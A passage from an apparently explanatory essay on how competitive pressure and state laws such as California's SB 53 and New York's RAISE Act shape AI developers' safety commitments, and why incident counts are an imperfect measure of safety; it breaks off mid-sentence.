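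Rivals may put more pressure on a developer than shareholders do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal for common limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. A voluntary agreement is unstable for the same reason in Dow and colleagues' short-termism trap.

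A law can enforce such an agreement. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory safety rules that would apply only to the few best-resourced developers, and says that OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before. This fits the view that developers would accept a slower pace more readily if their rivals had to accept it too, though a company can publicly support rules in general while resisting strict ones.

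### What the state laws measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its fines for a first violation are capped at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

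The reporting duties have deadlines measured in days and cover incidents that have already happened. The frameworks can address risks that are years away, but a reader can't tell whether one made a disaster in 2035 less likely. As The Paypers describes them, neither the reporting duties nor the framework requirement covers how much a developer spends on safety or how that spending changes before a funding round. If legislators and journalists use AI to compare developers, they will find incident counts much easier to compare than frameworks.

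Incident counts are also a flawed measure, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect. A developer that looks harder for problems will report more of them, so a low count can mean either that a developer is safe or that it isn't looking carefully.

Yet near-term incidents can be good evidence about more distant dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed...
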